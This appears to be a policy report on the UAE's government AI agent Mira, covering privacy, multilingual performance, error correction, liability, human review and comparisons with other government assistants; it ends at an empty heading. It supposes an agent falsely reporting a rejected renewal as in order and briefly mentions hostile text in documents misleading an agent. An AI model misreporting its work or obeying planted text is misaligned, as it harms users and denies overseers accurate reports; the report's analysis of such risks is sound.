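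This explains why people may find a promise of privacy less persuasive in the UAE than in a country with an independent regulator and a critical press. It does not show that the government intends to use Mira for surveillance.

The best reply is that the government already has these records. The identity authority knows every resident's address and sponsor, the labour ministry has the contracts, and public hospitals have their patients' files. A security agency could presumably combine one person's records now. Mira would give it little new information apart from the conversations.

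I think this reply is right about security agencies but weaker about everyone else. Today, a school employee who is curious about a neighbour's immigration case would need a friend at another authority to look it up. A badly designed Mira could remove that obstacle. Joining records also makes it easier to use them for new purposes. A future government might decide to check school attendance before renewing a family's permits, even if nobody planned this when the records were joined.

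How Mira handles personal data will therefore matter more than the fact that it exists. Mira could fetch one record for each request and then delete its copy, leaving the files where they are now. Or it could build a permanent profile of each user, which would make it faster and better at predicting what people need. Officials have promised a proactive assistant, which makes a permanent profile more likely, but they have not described what Mira will keep or for how long.

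The government's stated safeguards are its own infrastructure, the zero trust policy and the security of UAE Pass. Mira Sultan of Digital Dubai told Alzaabi that "robust privacy and data protection frameworks" governed the use of AI in UAE Pass. These measures should help against hackers and careless employees, but much less against misuse that the government itself authorises.

A log showing users who has opened their data would do more to earn their trust. Estonia lets people look up which public bodies have accessed their data, and UAE Pass already keeps a history of the document requests its users receive. Mira could show Salama that the passport authority opened her file on Tuesday for her renewal and that no one opened her health record. The log would probably leave out access by security agencies, but it would reveal officials who looked at records out of curiosity.

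### Keeping people in control of their agents

Bin Bishr's argument that people should control their AI agents appeared a week after the launch. Her warning carries some weight because she helped build UAE Pass, which Mira will probably depend on. According to her biography at SRTIP, a technology park in Sharjah, she used to run Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital-government department, and led the UAE Pass project there in 2018.

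To have control over her personal data, Salama would need to see every permission she has given Mira on one page, in words she understands. She should be able to withdraw one permission without losing the others, and the withdrawal should take effect at every ministry at once. A settings page with a single switch for "personalised services" would not be enough, because she would have to choose between granting Mira every permission and giving up the assistant.

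The ministries also need to know whether they are dealing with Salama or with software acting for her. Middle East AI News' *An Emirates ID for AI Agents* proposes giving each agent its own identity, which would show who issued it and what the agent may do. The authorities could check and revoke this identity. UAE Pass already provides some of the parts, since it offers personal signatures and, for organisations, an electronic seal equivalent to a company stamp. If Mira put a seal on each application and Salama signed it, the file would show which system prepared it and who approved it.

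An agent's identity would do more to protect ministries from impostors than to protect Salama from Mira. Her control over her data depends on whether she can refuse access to it. If she declines to let Mira read her health record, for example, Mira should still renew her passport.

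## Serving people in their own languages

Salama can deal with Mira in Arabic, the country's official language. Most people in the UAE did not grow up speaking it, and many of those who depend on federal permits read neither Arabic nor English well.

### Who Mira has to understand

The UAE has about 11 million people, and nearly nine in ten are foreign nationals by the usual estimate, which relies on old data. The last full federal census, in 2005, counted 4.1 million people, a fifth of them Emirati. In 2010 the government estimated that about 950,000 of the country's 8.3 million people, or 11.5%, were Emirati. It publishes newer totals but no regular breakdown by nationality, so figures for individual communities mostly come from embassies. An embassy may count people who have gone home and miss others who never registered.

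The ranges below are therefore rough. The Emirati figure extrapolates from 2010.

| Nationality | Approximate number | Common languages |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 3.5 to 4.3 million | Malayalam, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and others |
| Pakistani | 1.5 to 1.8 million | Urdu as a shared language, with Punjabi or Pashto often spoken at home |
| Bangladeshi | 0.7 to 1 million | Bengali |
| Emirati | About 1 million | Emirati Arabic |
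| Filipino | 0.7 to 1 million | Filipino (based on Tagalog), Cebuano, English |
| Egyptian | Several hundred thousand | Egyptian Arabic |

Nationality is a poor guide to which languages Mira needs most. A Filipino nurse or an Indian accountant may prefer English for official business because they learned words like "sponsor" and "visa" in English. A Pakistani labourer may speak Pashto at home and understand Urdu, but have trouble reading either. Ranking languages by number of speakers probably understates the need for Bengali, because many Bangladeshis in the UAE do manual work and had little schooling in English.

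### What officials promised

Bin Taliah made the clearest promise, saying in reporter Saseendran's paraphrase that Mira would overcome language barriers and that users could explain what they need in their preferred language. The paraphrase does not specify any languages.

Sheikh Mohammed's wording is looser. On 23 November, according to Al Bayan, he said that users could speak to Mira "بلغته البسيطة", literally "in his simple language". An Arabic reader could easily take this to mean everyday wording instead of official jargon. Two days later, in the English text that Gulf News published, he said that people could speak to the government "in their own language", which suggests a choice of languages, and get services "in their own words", which again suggests plain speech. If Mira understood only colloquial Arabic and English, that would arguably fulfil Sheikh Mohammed's promise but not bin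 Taliah's.

The government has not published a list of Mira's languages. Ali (2026) reported in *UAE to launch Urdu-speaking AI assistant Meera for government services in March* that Urdu will be among them, but named no official as the source. Urdu would be an obvious choice, so the report may well be right.

Existing federal services do not support a full conversation in most languages. The main government portal lets users switch between English and Arabic, according to a UAE Government guide. U-Ask translates its answers into more than 30 languages. Interpreting a question asked in Bengali is harder than translating an answer into it, and it is unclear how well U-Ask does this.

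*Eida website has languages of your choice* (Shaaban and Hoath, 2015) reported that the federal identity authority would add guidance in Urdu, Malayalam, Tagalog, Russian and Mandarin to its website. Since 2016, the labour ministry has provided standard job offers in 11 languages, including Bengali, Hindi, Malayalam, Nepali, Tamil and Urdu, so that recruits can read the terms before they sign. These offers are fixed templates, which a translator can check once and the ministry can use thousands of times.

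Two examples from Dubai suggest that assistants may support fewer languages when they have to carry out transactions. Dubai Municipality's digital spokesman, Saeed, speaks four languages, according to Gulf News' *You can talk to Saeed in Arabic, English, Urdu and Chinese*, but mainly presents news and information. Mahboub, which lets people pay fines and renew vehicle registrations, provides 330 services in only Arabic and English, according to RTA, Dubai's transport authority.

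If Mira offered each of the federal government's 1,633 services in 30 languages, it would have nearly 49,000 service-language combinations to test. It would be more sensible to start with perhaps six languages for transactions and offer only general information in the others, as long as Mira told users what was available in their language.

### Answering directly or translating

Suppose a Pakistani driver types "mera visa kal khatam", which could mean "my visa expires tomorrow" or "my visa expired yesterday". In Urdu and Hindi, *kal* means both "tomorrow" and "yesterday", and the driver has left out the verb that would show which he means. If Mira's model reads Urdu directly, it can detect the ambiguity and look up the expiry date. If a separate program first translates the message into English, it has to pick one meaning, and the agent might receive "my visa expired yesterday" with no sign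 that the original was ambiguous.

Translating first still has advantages. Developers can test the agent thoroughly in one language, and they can replace a weak Bengali translator without changing anything else. An official who takes over a case also gets a record they can read.

One compromise is to talk to users in their own language while keeping the rules, records and tool descriptions in a single language. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adapting τ²-bench to Filipino and four other languages. On average, three models completed 62% of the tasks in English and 61% when only the conversation switched to another language. Success fell to 51% when the rules, tools and database switched too, and the result for Filipino was the same.

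Some of the fall may come from the test itself, because the researchers translated the material by machine and their simulated customers made more serious mistakes in languages other than English. The agents most often failed by skipping required actions, breaking rules or misreading the task, and far less often by filling in a tool's fields wrongly. A ministry that translates its procedures for Mira should therefore take most care with conditions and exceptions.

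The compromise may work less well in the UAE, because many of the underlying rules and records are in Arabic, not English. A Filipino resident's request would then combine Tagalog with Arabic, which Nguyen and colleagues did not test. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026) found that models called tools 5–10% less accurately on average when users wrote in Arabic. Accuracy fell by a similar amount whether the tool descriptions were in Arabic or English, so changing the language of the descriptions did not help in this test.

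Developers can also train a model on examples of tool use in Arabic. In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) translated two datasets into Arabic to study whether this training is necessary or whether models can transfer the skill from English. The same question arises for Bengali and Malayalam, for which developers have fewer examples.

### Speech and text

Speech matters most to people who cannot read well, but current systems are weaker at it. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on calls from simulated callers in six languages, with 50 customer-service tasks in each of three industries. The Hindi callers included one who spoke fast Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and one whose Hindi leaned towards Urdu.

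Average task completion across five voice systems was within 3.2 percentage points of English in Hindi. This is the most encouraging result for Mira, since Hindi is widely understood among Indians in the UAE and spoken Urdu is very close to it. Task completion was 14.7 points below English in Korean and 8.4 points below in Mandarin, so voice systems can still do badly in a language with many speakers and plenty of training text.

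Text agents beat voice agents in every language, by 17 to 41 points. The text agents used different models, so sound alone doesn't explain the gap. The most successful voice system completed 75% of tasks across the six languages. But its calls averaged almost 25 minutes, about twice as long as the others', so a labourer calling during a lunch break might not have time to finish.

The voice systems also mispronounced or garbled some of what they said. Errors in numbers, dates or currency affected about 1.5% of utterances. The simulated callers read a transcript instead of listening, so these errors could not cause a task to fail, but a real caller who hears the wrong appointment date will turn up on the wrong day. Mira should show dates and amounts on screen as well as reading them out, and offer to repeat them for people who can't read.

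Developers can build a voice agent from one model that handles sound directly, or from a speech recogniser that passes text to an ordinary language model. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) tested spoken tool use in Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and three other Indian languages, and found that agents with a separate recogniser did clearly better. Models that handle sound directly have improved since, but a recogniser still leaves a transcript, which helps if someone later disputes what they asked for.

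A voice agent also has to know when a caller has finished speaking. People often pause during government calls to find a document, and an agent may mistake the silence for the end of an answer. *IndicFDB* (2026) measures how agents handle pauses and interruptions, using 12,350 samples in ten languages spoken in India, including Bengali and Malayalam. It does not measure whether agents complete a task.

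### Dialects and mixed languages

Arabic speakers write formal documents in Modern Standard Arabic but talk in dialects that differ considerably. "I want to renew my card" begins with a different verb in Cairo than in Abu Dhabi. Some Gulf speakers also pronounce *j* as *y*, so *masjid* (mosque) becomes *masyid*, which can cause errors in a speech recogniser trained mostly on newsreaders.

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) found that models did substantially better in Modern Standard Arabic than in dialect on a multiple-choice test of cultural understanding. This was true of both models built for Arabic and general multilingual models, so choosing an Arabic model would not by itself solve the problem. However, the test is weak evidence of how often a model would misunderstand a request for an identity card, because people use a fairly small vocabulary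 for such requests.

The UAE builds its own Arabic models. In January 2026 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi reported that its largest Falcon-H1 Arabic model scored about 75% on a public leaderboard of Arabic tests. The tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so the score is only indirect evidence of how well the model would complete transactions. That month the institute also published Alyah, a test of the Emirati dialect. *Jais 3* (2026) presents a newer Arabic-centred model designed for agent work and cites Alyah. A team choosing a model for Mira could test both dialect and agent work by having Emirati speakers ask for real services and checking whether the agent delivers them.

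Including Emirati speakers would still leave out one of the Gulf's most common ways of talking, the pidgin that South Asian workers and Arab employers often use with each other. It simplifies Arabic grammar and adds words from Hindi, Urdu and English. A worker may speak it confidently and assume that Mira will understand. People also type Urdu, Malayalam and Arabic in Latin letters, with no standard spelling, and switch languages mid-sentence. Mira should follow the user's mixture without first asking them to pick a language from a menu, but let them change the language of its replies.

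### Names in two alphabets

Rafiq is a fictional electrician whose Bangladeshi passport gives his name as "Md Rafiqul Islam". "Md" is a common abbreviation of Mohammad in Bangladesh. An Arabic record would probably spell the name out as محمد, and a program converting it back into Latin letters could produce Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed. A search for the exact name on the passport might then find nothing. Arabic also has no letter for *p*, so an Indian user called Priya may become "Briya" when her name is converted back from Arabic.

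Ray and colleagues found that the script used in a database can greatly affect how well a system performs. On 30 shopping tasks in Hindi, one system succeeded in 63% when the database held names in Latin letters and 37% when it held them in Hindi script. A second system scored 60% both times. The size of the first system's drop is uncertain because there were so few tasks and each was attempted only once, but a developer who tested only one model could easily miss a problem like this.

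Korean and Mandarin speakers gave their family name first, and agents often put it in the field for the given name. Similar mix-ups are likely in the UAE, since many people from southern India use a single name or an initial instead of a family name.

Mira can avoid most of this by using the identity number that comes with a UAE Pass login. Names will still cause trouble with documents from abroad, such as marriage certificates, and with new arrivals who don't yet have an Emirates ID. When two spellings seem to belong to the same person, Mira should show both and ask. Changing a name without asking could leave someone with a residence permit that doesn't match their passport.

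### Where the evidence is thin

Few tests cover both the UAE's main languages and the completion of tasks. The table shows the closest evidence for each.

| Language | Closest test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | Kubrak and colleagues, on calling tools | Whether the agent would complete a whole transaction |
| Arabic dialects | *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, on culture | Any use of tools |
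| Hindi | Ray and colleagues, on completing tasks by voice | Government procedures |
| Urdu | Ray and colleagues' Urdu-leaning Hindi caller | Written Urdu, which uses a different script and more Persian and Arabic vocabulary |
| Bengali and Malayalam | *VoiceAgentBench*, on calling tools by voice | Long conversations that end in a changed record |
| Filipino | Nguyen and colleagues, on completing tasks in text | Speech, and mixtures of Tagalog and English |

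Newer models would probably score higher on all of these tests, but the gaps between languages may not close as fast as scores rise, especially for Bengali and Malayalam, which have less training material.

### What a user agrees to

Arabic has official status under the UAE's constitution, and Sheikh Mohammed launched a charter to promote its use in 2012, as described in The National's *For endangered languages to survive people have to converse in them*. Federal forms often have English beside the Arabic, but courts outside the English-language financial free zones generally work in Arabic and require certified translations of foreign documents. If the Arabic and foreign texts of an employment contract conflict, the Arabic generally prevails. There are some exceptions for users' convenience, such as the Hindi that Abu Dhabi's courts added to their labour claim forms in 2019.

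A summary by Mira would have a weaker status than any of these texts. Suppose Rafiq receives a job offer in Arabic with a basic salary of 1,200 dirhams a month and a housing allowance of 600. He asks Mira to summarize it, Mira answers in Bengali that the job pays 1,800 dirhams, and he accepts.

Mira's answer is correct, but it leaves out the important fact that the payment workers receive when they leave a job depends on basic salary alone. The rate is 21 days' pay for each of the first five years, so after five years Rafiq would get 4,200 dirhams, though he might have expected 6,300 from the summary. He has most likely still agreed to the Arabic terms. UAE contract law offers some relief for serious mistakes, but his employer could reply that the offer was accurate and that somebody else wrote the summary.

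Rafiq would have a better argument if he were applying to the government itself, because the government would have written both the Arabic form and the software that explained it to him. If Mira failed to translate a declaration that he had no other job, it would be unfair to penalise him for a false statement that he never saw. The government could settle this when it publishes Mira's terms of use, by promising not to penalise anyone for relying on Mira's translation in good faith.

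A disclaimer that "the Arabic version prevails" would protect the government but would not help Rafiq understand the offer. For standard documents, Mira could use translations checked by a person, as the labour ministry does with its job offers, and let the model answer questions about them. It could copy salaries, fees and dates directly from the Arabic record. It should also save the Bengali text Rafiq saw, along with the Arabic text he signed, so that a court could tell what he had read.

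### How an average can hide one language

The table uses invented numbers to show how Mira could have a good overall result while failing one group. "Completed" means the request ended in the correct official result at the first attempt.

| Language (invented figures) | Requests | Completed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,000 | 48,000 | 96% |
| Arabic | 30,000 | 29,100 | 97% |
| Hindi and Urdu | 12,000 | 11,040 | 92% |
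| Malayalam | 4,000 | 3,520 | 88% |
| Bengali | 3,000 | 2,100 | 70% |
| Filipino | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| **All** | **100,000** | **94,660** | **94.7%** |

The overall completion rate of 94.7% obscures the fact that Mira fails three in ten Bengali speakers. The average also gives managers the wrong incentive. Raising the Bengali rate to 96% would add 780 completed requests, while raising the English rate from 96% to 98% would add 1,000, so a team with a single overall target would do better to work on English.

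The problem could be worse than the table shows. A Bengali speaker who fails twice may ask a nephew to make the request in English, and Mira would then record an English success. Others may give up before Mira identifies a request. Recording the language people first use with Mira, and whether they later switch, would reveal some of these cases.

A fair test would use the same tasks in every language and report the completion rate for each, separating speech from text and listing the main Arabic dialects individually. Native speakers should write the requests, because translated English sentences are tidier than what people type. A larger test would measure the rate more precisely. If the true rate is 90%, the margin of error is about six points either way with 100 requests and about two with 1,000.

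The government should also test Mira on each task several times in each language. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, agents completed roughly 41% of tasks three times in a row in English, and roughly 32% when everything was in another language. Models that did well in English usually did well in other languages, but consistency in English was a much poorer guide to consistency in other languages, particularly Thai. Good English results in March would therefore not be enough to show that Mira is ready to renew permits in Bengali.

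## Catching errors and putting them right

A user who doesn't understand one of Mira's answers can ask again. An application that Mira has sent by mistake is harder to correct, because somebody has to notice the mistake, reverse it and decide who pays for the damage. Officials have said far less about correcting such mistakes than about how much time Mira will save.

### The errors that matter most

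| Error | Example | How it would show | Who would notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Mira tells a resident's widow that she has 30 days to leave the country, when she has six months | She gives up her flat and books a flight | Perhaps a relative or lawyer, perhaps nobody |
| Wrong service chosen | Mira reports a passport as lost instead of renewing it | The old passport stops working | The holder, possibly at the airport |
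| Wrong data submitted | An application contains an old address | The document goes to the wrong place | The applicant or the courier |
| Missed deadline | An application stays unsent after a system failure | A fine appears | The resident, unless the government tracks open cases |
| Wrongful refusal | Mira tells a mother that she can't sponsor her son, although she qualifies | She receives a refusal, or never applies | The mother, if she knows the rules |
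| Unwanted action | Mira renews a domestic worker's permit when she had planned to leave | A charge or a notice arrives | The sponsor who paid, and later the worker |

Users would discover most of these errors themselves, often after the damage was done. Missed deadlines are the easiest for the government to catch before users do, since a simple program can compare expiry dates with open applications and alert an official.

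Bad advice is much harder to detect because it may leave no official file. If the residency authority rejects the mother's application, she can contest the decision, but if Mira tells her that she doesn't qualify, she may give up without applying, and no ministry will count her as refused. Mira could reduce this risk by always letting people apply anyway, and by recording each "you are not eligible" as a refusal that officials can check.

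Hostile text in the documents and messages that an agent reads can also mislead it into making any of these errors.

### The governance framework of May 2026

On 18 May 2026 the Cabinet approved a framework setting out what each ministry and federal entity must do in the agentic AI project. The government doesn't appear to have published the text. According to the fullest official account, from Dubai Media Office, each entity must form a team under its minister or head, made up of the leaders responsible for services, operations, digital transformation and AI. Each team must carry out its entity's move to agentic AI, set targets and choose indicators to measure progress.

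This makes a named person in each entity responsible for adopting the technology. It doesn't establish who answers to a resident when an agent makes a mistake, particularly if the mistake involves two entities. The summary also leaves out which decisions need a person and what the agents must log.

Other statements only partly fill the first of these gaps, and they suggest different answers. In April the government planned systems that would manage operations "without human intervention", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. By August, The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) described officials as keeping judgement over "consequential matters", but it cited no official text and didn't define the phrase. A refused work permit is surely consequential, and a renewal sent to the wrong address could be too if it makes the applicant miss a funeral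 abroad.

*The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* supports human oversight to correct errors and biases, but only as a general principle. The government's guide for designing services is slightly more practical because it limits assistants to authorised actions. A published list of these actions would show residents what Mira may do without an official.

The rules for health care may become clearer. At the May meeting, the Cabinet also approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care, which will cover legal liability and patients' rights. But the Cabinet gave no date for the law, and health is among Mira's first services.

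Specialists quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAEs push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* want more specific duties. One of them, Pagar, argues that every AI system should have a designated owner responsible for its performance and risks throughout its life, and that people should be able to challenge decisions where necessary. Mira's owner would need the authority to suspend a faulty service at another ministry. A minister whose performance review depends on fast adoption might be reluctant to do that.

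### Choosing when an official should check

When Salama confirms her passport application, she is checking Mira's work. She can spot an old address, but she probably can't tell whether Mira has applied the right rule. Her check doesn't count as human review, which requires an official who can change the outcome.

Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that governments should decide in advance which decisions software can make alone, which need human review and which people must lead. Government entities could have an official check every action Mira takes, only the risky ones, or a sample afterwards. The table shows estimates of the staff needed for these checks if Mira handled all of the federal government's 308 million yearly digital transactions. The share of actions checked and the time per check are assumptions, and the estimates are based on a full-time employee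 working 1,640 hours a year.

| When officials check | Share checked | Time per check | Full-time staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every act | 100% | 2 minutes | About 6,300 |
| Before risky acts only | 5% | 10 minutes | About 1,600 |
| A sample afterwards | 1% | 10 minutes | About 300 |

Checking everything would take thousands of employees and bring back the queues that Mira is supposed to remove. Checking a 1% sample takes far less work and is good at revealing patterns, such as Mira confusing two kinds of permit after a model update. But it would miss 99% of individual errors and find the rest too late to prevent them.

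Entities could sensibly check a sample of routine approvals and require a person to approve any refusal, cancellation or other step that is hard to reverse. The labour ministry's quota system already does something similar by sending some requests to a committee. Human review of these steps protects applicants well but does less to stop software from approving a forged document, so entities would still need to sample approvals carefully.

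### How well people catch AI errors

Human review helps only if the reviewers notice mistakes, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

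Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in simulated baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer at the residency authority might face a similar problem if Mira were right 99% of the time, and staying alert would get harder as Mira improved.

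Not every study finds that people defer to software. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring about officials' attitude to AI, but an official who trusts algorithms and colleagues equally could still accept wrong advice from either.

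People can also make a good system worse by overruling it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people alone did better than the AI alone. This is a good reason to give officials the cases they understand best, such as unusual family circumstances, instead of asking them to recheck expiry dates.

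*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing its suggestion, though they liked these versions less. An entity could use this approach when staff review refusals, where the extra time is easiest to justify. It could also slip known errors into the review queue, as airports do with fake weapons in X-ray images, and measure how many its staff find.

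Most of these experiments used images or short written cases, and none tested officials reviewing a government agent. They support the need to test review more strongly than they support any estimate of the share of Mira's errors officials would catch.

### A residence renewal that is 20 days late

Suppose Rafiq's employer asks Mira to renew Rafiq's residence permit. Mira attaches the previous year's insurance certificate, the authority's system rejects the application, and Mira wrongly reports that everything is in order. The employer discovers the problem 20 days later.

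The cost depends on when the renewal would otherwise have gone through. Residents may stay for a grace period after a permit expires. This is 30 days for most standard employment visas and up to 180 for groups such as holders of long-term "golden" visas, according to Husain's *Expired UAE residence visa?* (Gulf News, updated July 2026). The UAE Government's *Renewing your residence visa* puts the overstay fine at 50 dirhams (about $14) a day, and Gulf News' *Visa holders can be fined for not exiting or adjusting status* says it applies only after the grace period. The UAE Government's *Visa fees* (2026), updated in July, confirms the fine but does not give the amount.

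Rafiq has a 30-day grace period, so a 20-day delay would have these effects:

| Without the error, the renewal finishes | With the error, it finishes | Days past the grace period | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days before expiry | 15 days after expiry | 0 | None |
| 20 days after expiry | 40 days after expiry | 10 | 500 dirhams |
| 30 days after expiry | 50 days after expiry | 20 | 1,000 dirhams |

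In the worst case, the fine would take most of Rafiq's monthly basic salary of 1,200 dirhams. His Emirates ID expires with the permit, and the usual fine for a late card, 20 dirhams a day after the first 30 days, could add another 400 dirhams. He may also have trouble using his bank account or travelling, which could cost him more than the fines.

Mira might make the delay worse by resubmitting a rejected document. In 2022 the authority cancelled a renewal application if the applicant uploaded the wrong documents more than three times, according to The National's *UAE visa overstay fines cut from Dh100 to Dh50 per day* (2022). If that rule still applies, Mira could use up every attempt in a few seconds by repeatedly uploading the same certificate. It should stop after the first rejection and ask the employer.

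An assistant could also get grace periods wrong. Husain's list puts workers at the two highest skill levels in both the six-month group and the 90-day group. An experienced official may know which rule takes priority, but the authority would have to spell it out for Mira.

### Who should pay

Rafiq shouldn't pay, because he made no mistake and may never have seen the application. His employer shouldn't pay either if it gave Mira the right information and relied on the message that everything was in order. The employer would be responsible if Mira had correctly reported the rejection and the employer had ignored it for 20 days.

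That leaves the residency authority and whoever operates Mira. The simplest solution is for the authority to cancel the fine immediately and settle with the operator later. Cancelling costs the government almost nothing, since it would not have collected the money without Mira's error. The authority has waived fines before for people who were not at fault, including those who couldn't leave the UAE from March 2026 because of airspace closures and suspended flights, according to EY's *UAE cancels waiver of overstay fines and introduces 30-day grace period* (2026). That waiver was a humanitarian measure in a regional emergency. It shows that the authority can waive fines on a large scale, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a waiver after a software error.

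The authority or the operator should pay for the mistake, whichever could have prevented it. The operator should pay if Mira chose the wrong certificate, and the authority should pay if its system returned an old certificate labelled as current. They could settle this only with a log of what Mira requested, received and submitted, and what it told the employer. If the log is missing, the government should pay, because the employer had no way to keep one.

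A private supplier might share the bill under its contract, but Rafiq shouldn't have to find out which company supplied the model. Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, argues that agencies should be accountable for the AI their vendors use as well as their own. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a company, Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

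UAE law is less clear. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for companies, finds no separate rules on the liability of boards and officers for AI. The general negligence rules in the Civil Transactions Law of 2025 may cover harm from the way an organisation designs, deploys or oversees an AI system, but it is uncertain how a court would apply them to a federal ministry. Few people would hire a lawyer over a 1,000-dirham fine, so a published promise to cancel fines that Mira causes would help most users more than a right to sue.

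### Complaints and appeals

The government hasn't announced a complaint procedure for Mira, so users would probably start with the existing ones. Federal entities take complaints online, by phone and at service centres, and residents can ask the residency authorities to reduce or cancel a fine. If Rafiq's employer deducted the fine from his wages, Rafiq could complain to the labour ministry, which has been able to decide claims of up to 50,000 dirhams itself since 2024.

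A person can also ask a federal court to annul an administrative decision, generally within 60 days of learning about it. This is a stronger remedy, because a judge can overrule the authority. But it is available only once the authority has made a decision, so it doesn't help the mother whom Mira discouraged from applying, or someone whose application is stuck.

Existing complaint routes also require people to know which entity made the mistake. Rafiq's employer might complain to the residency authority, learn that Mira sent the wrong certificate, and then hear from Mira's team that the certificate came from an insurer's records. Mira is meant to work without users knowing which entity does what, and so should the complaints process. One office should take the complaint and get an answer from the other entities.

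People will also need a way to complain about Mira without using Mira. If the assistant misunderstood a request in Bengali, it may misunderstand the complaint as well. A phone line with human interpreters would solve this, as long as the person answering can see the log and correct the application.

Time limits for resolving complaints matter as much as access to the complaints process. If a fine grows by 50 dirhams a day while an official investigates, a resident may pay just to end the matter. The authority could stop the daily fine on the date of the complaint and restart it only if the complaint fails.

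### Robodebt, an older warning

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly automated decisions can go wrong when people struggle to challenge them. From 2015 the government used software to flag welfare recipients for supposedly under-reporting their income. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

Suppose a shop worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging made it look as if the worker had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The welfare agency then treated the difference as a debt unless the worker could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

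The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Members of an appeals tribunal started ruling against such debts in 2017. The government didn't challenge those rulings, but it kept using the method for everyone else until late 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court. In 2023 a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

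Mira is meant to file requests that people have made, whereas Robodebt demanded money from people who had asked for nothing. Salama can refuse to confirm an application, and she won't owe money if she doesn't respond. The causes of error would also differ. Robodebt's software used no language model and applied an unlawful rule exactly as officials had designed it, so checking the arithmetic in each case wouldn't have helped. Mira's mistakes are likely to vary more from case to case.

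The difference would shrink if Mira began acting without being asked, for example by charging fines to a saved card, or if government entities used agents to refuse applications. In either case, the government should have to prove its claim before a person pays or loses a permit. When someone wins an appeal, officials should look for everyone else with the same problem, which Australia's government failed to do for two years.

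### Training 80,000 employees

The May decisions included a plan to train 80,000 federal employees in agentic AI, from ministers to new recruits. Dubai Media Office lists five categories: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce, and people who will train others. A digital platform will adapt the lessons to each employee's job and ability. Its summary doesn't mention training in reviewing an agent's work or handling complaints about it, although either could be part of the programme.

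Al Gergawi said in June that agentic AI "does not replace people, it makes them more capable", TradeArabia reported. His ministry wants to move 75% of its own operations, services and specialised functions to agentic AI so that employees can concentrate on higher-value work. After Mira's launch, Al Hammouri told Al Bayan that staff would have more time for complex decisions, exceptional cases and oversight. He thinks retraining people and changing how institutions work is a bigger challenge than the technology.

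The labour ministry's quota system partly supports this idea, since many requests there still need a person. But there may not be enough complex cases to occupy everyone who now handles routine ones, and an employee who processes renewals quickly may not be good at investigating a disputed custody arrangement.

Automation can also remove the practice that makes people good at hard cases. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that operators in industrial plants lose skills when machines do the routine work, yet have to take over when something unusual happens. A new employee at the residency authority might learn what a normal application looks like by processing a thousand of them. If Mira processes all the normal applications, the employee will see mostly unusual ones. The authority could have new staff process some ordinary applications from start to finish, which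 would be slower but would teach them what to look for.

Employees also need permission to disagree with Mira. If managers reward staff for closing cases quickly, a reviewer who stops to question its output will look unproductive. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that workers blame leaders and safety teams, not employees, when unreviewed AI-written safety documents cause an injury. Government entities could likewise hold managers responsible if they give an official two minutes for a check that takes ten.

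## Results from government assistants already in use

The governments of Abu Dhabi and Ukraine offer the public AI assistants that carry out some transactions, while the British government's assistant only answers questions. New York City shut down its chatbot after more than two years of unreliable answers.

| | TAMM (Abu Dhabi) | Diia.AI (Ukraine) | GOV.UK Chat (UK) | MyCity chatbot (New York City) |
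|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Automatic tasks in October 2025 | Website in autumn 2025, mobile app in May 2026 | Pilots from 2024, app release in May 2026 | September 2023 |
| Answers or acts | Both | Both | Answers | Answered |
| Transactions | Licence renewals, bill payments, medical appointments and others | Income certificates, residence records, traffic fines | None | None |
| Usage | No figures for the AI functions | 3 million people in the mobile agent's first month | More than 10,000 people in the pilots | About 2,200 questions in two months of 2025 |
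| Measured errors | No figures | No figures | 10% of answers not fully accurate, according to the government | 7% to 15% of questions in one month, according to city auditors |
| Languages | Arabic and English | Ukrainian, others unclear | English | English, others unclear |
| Status in late 2026 | In use | In use and expanding | In use as an "experimental" tool | Closed in February 2026 |

### Abu Dhabi's "AI public servant"

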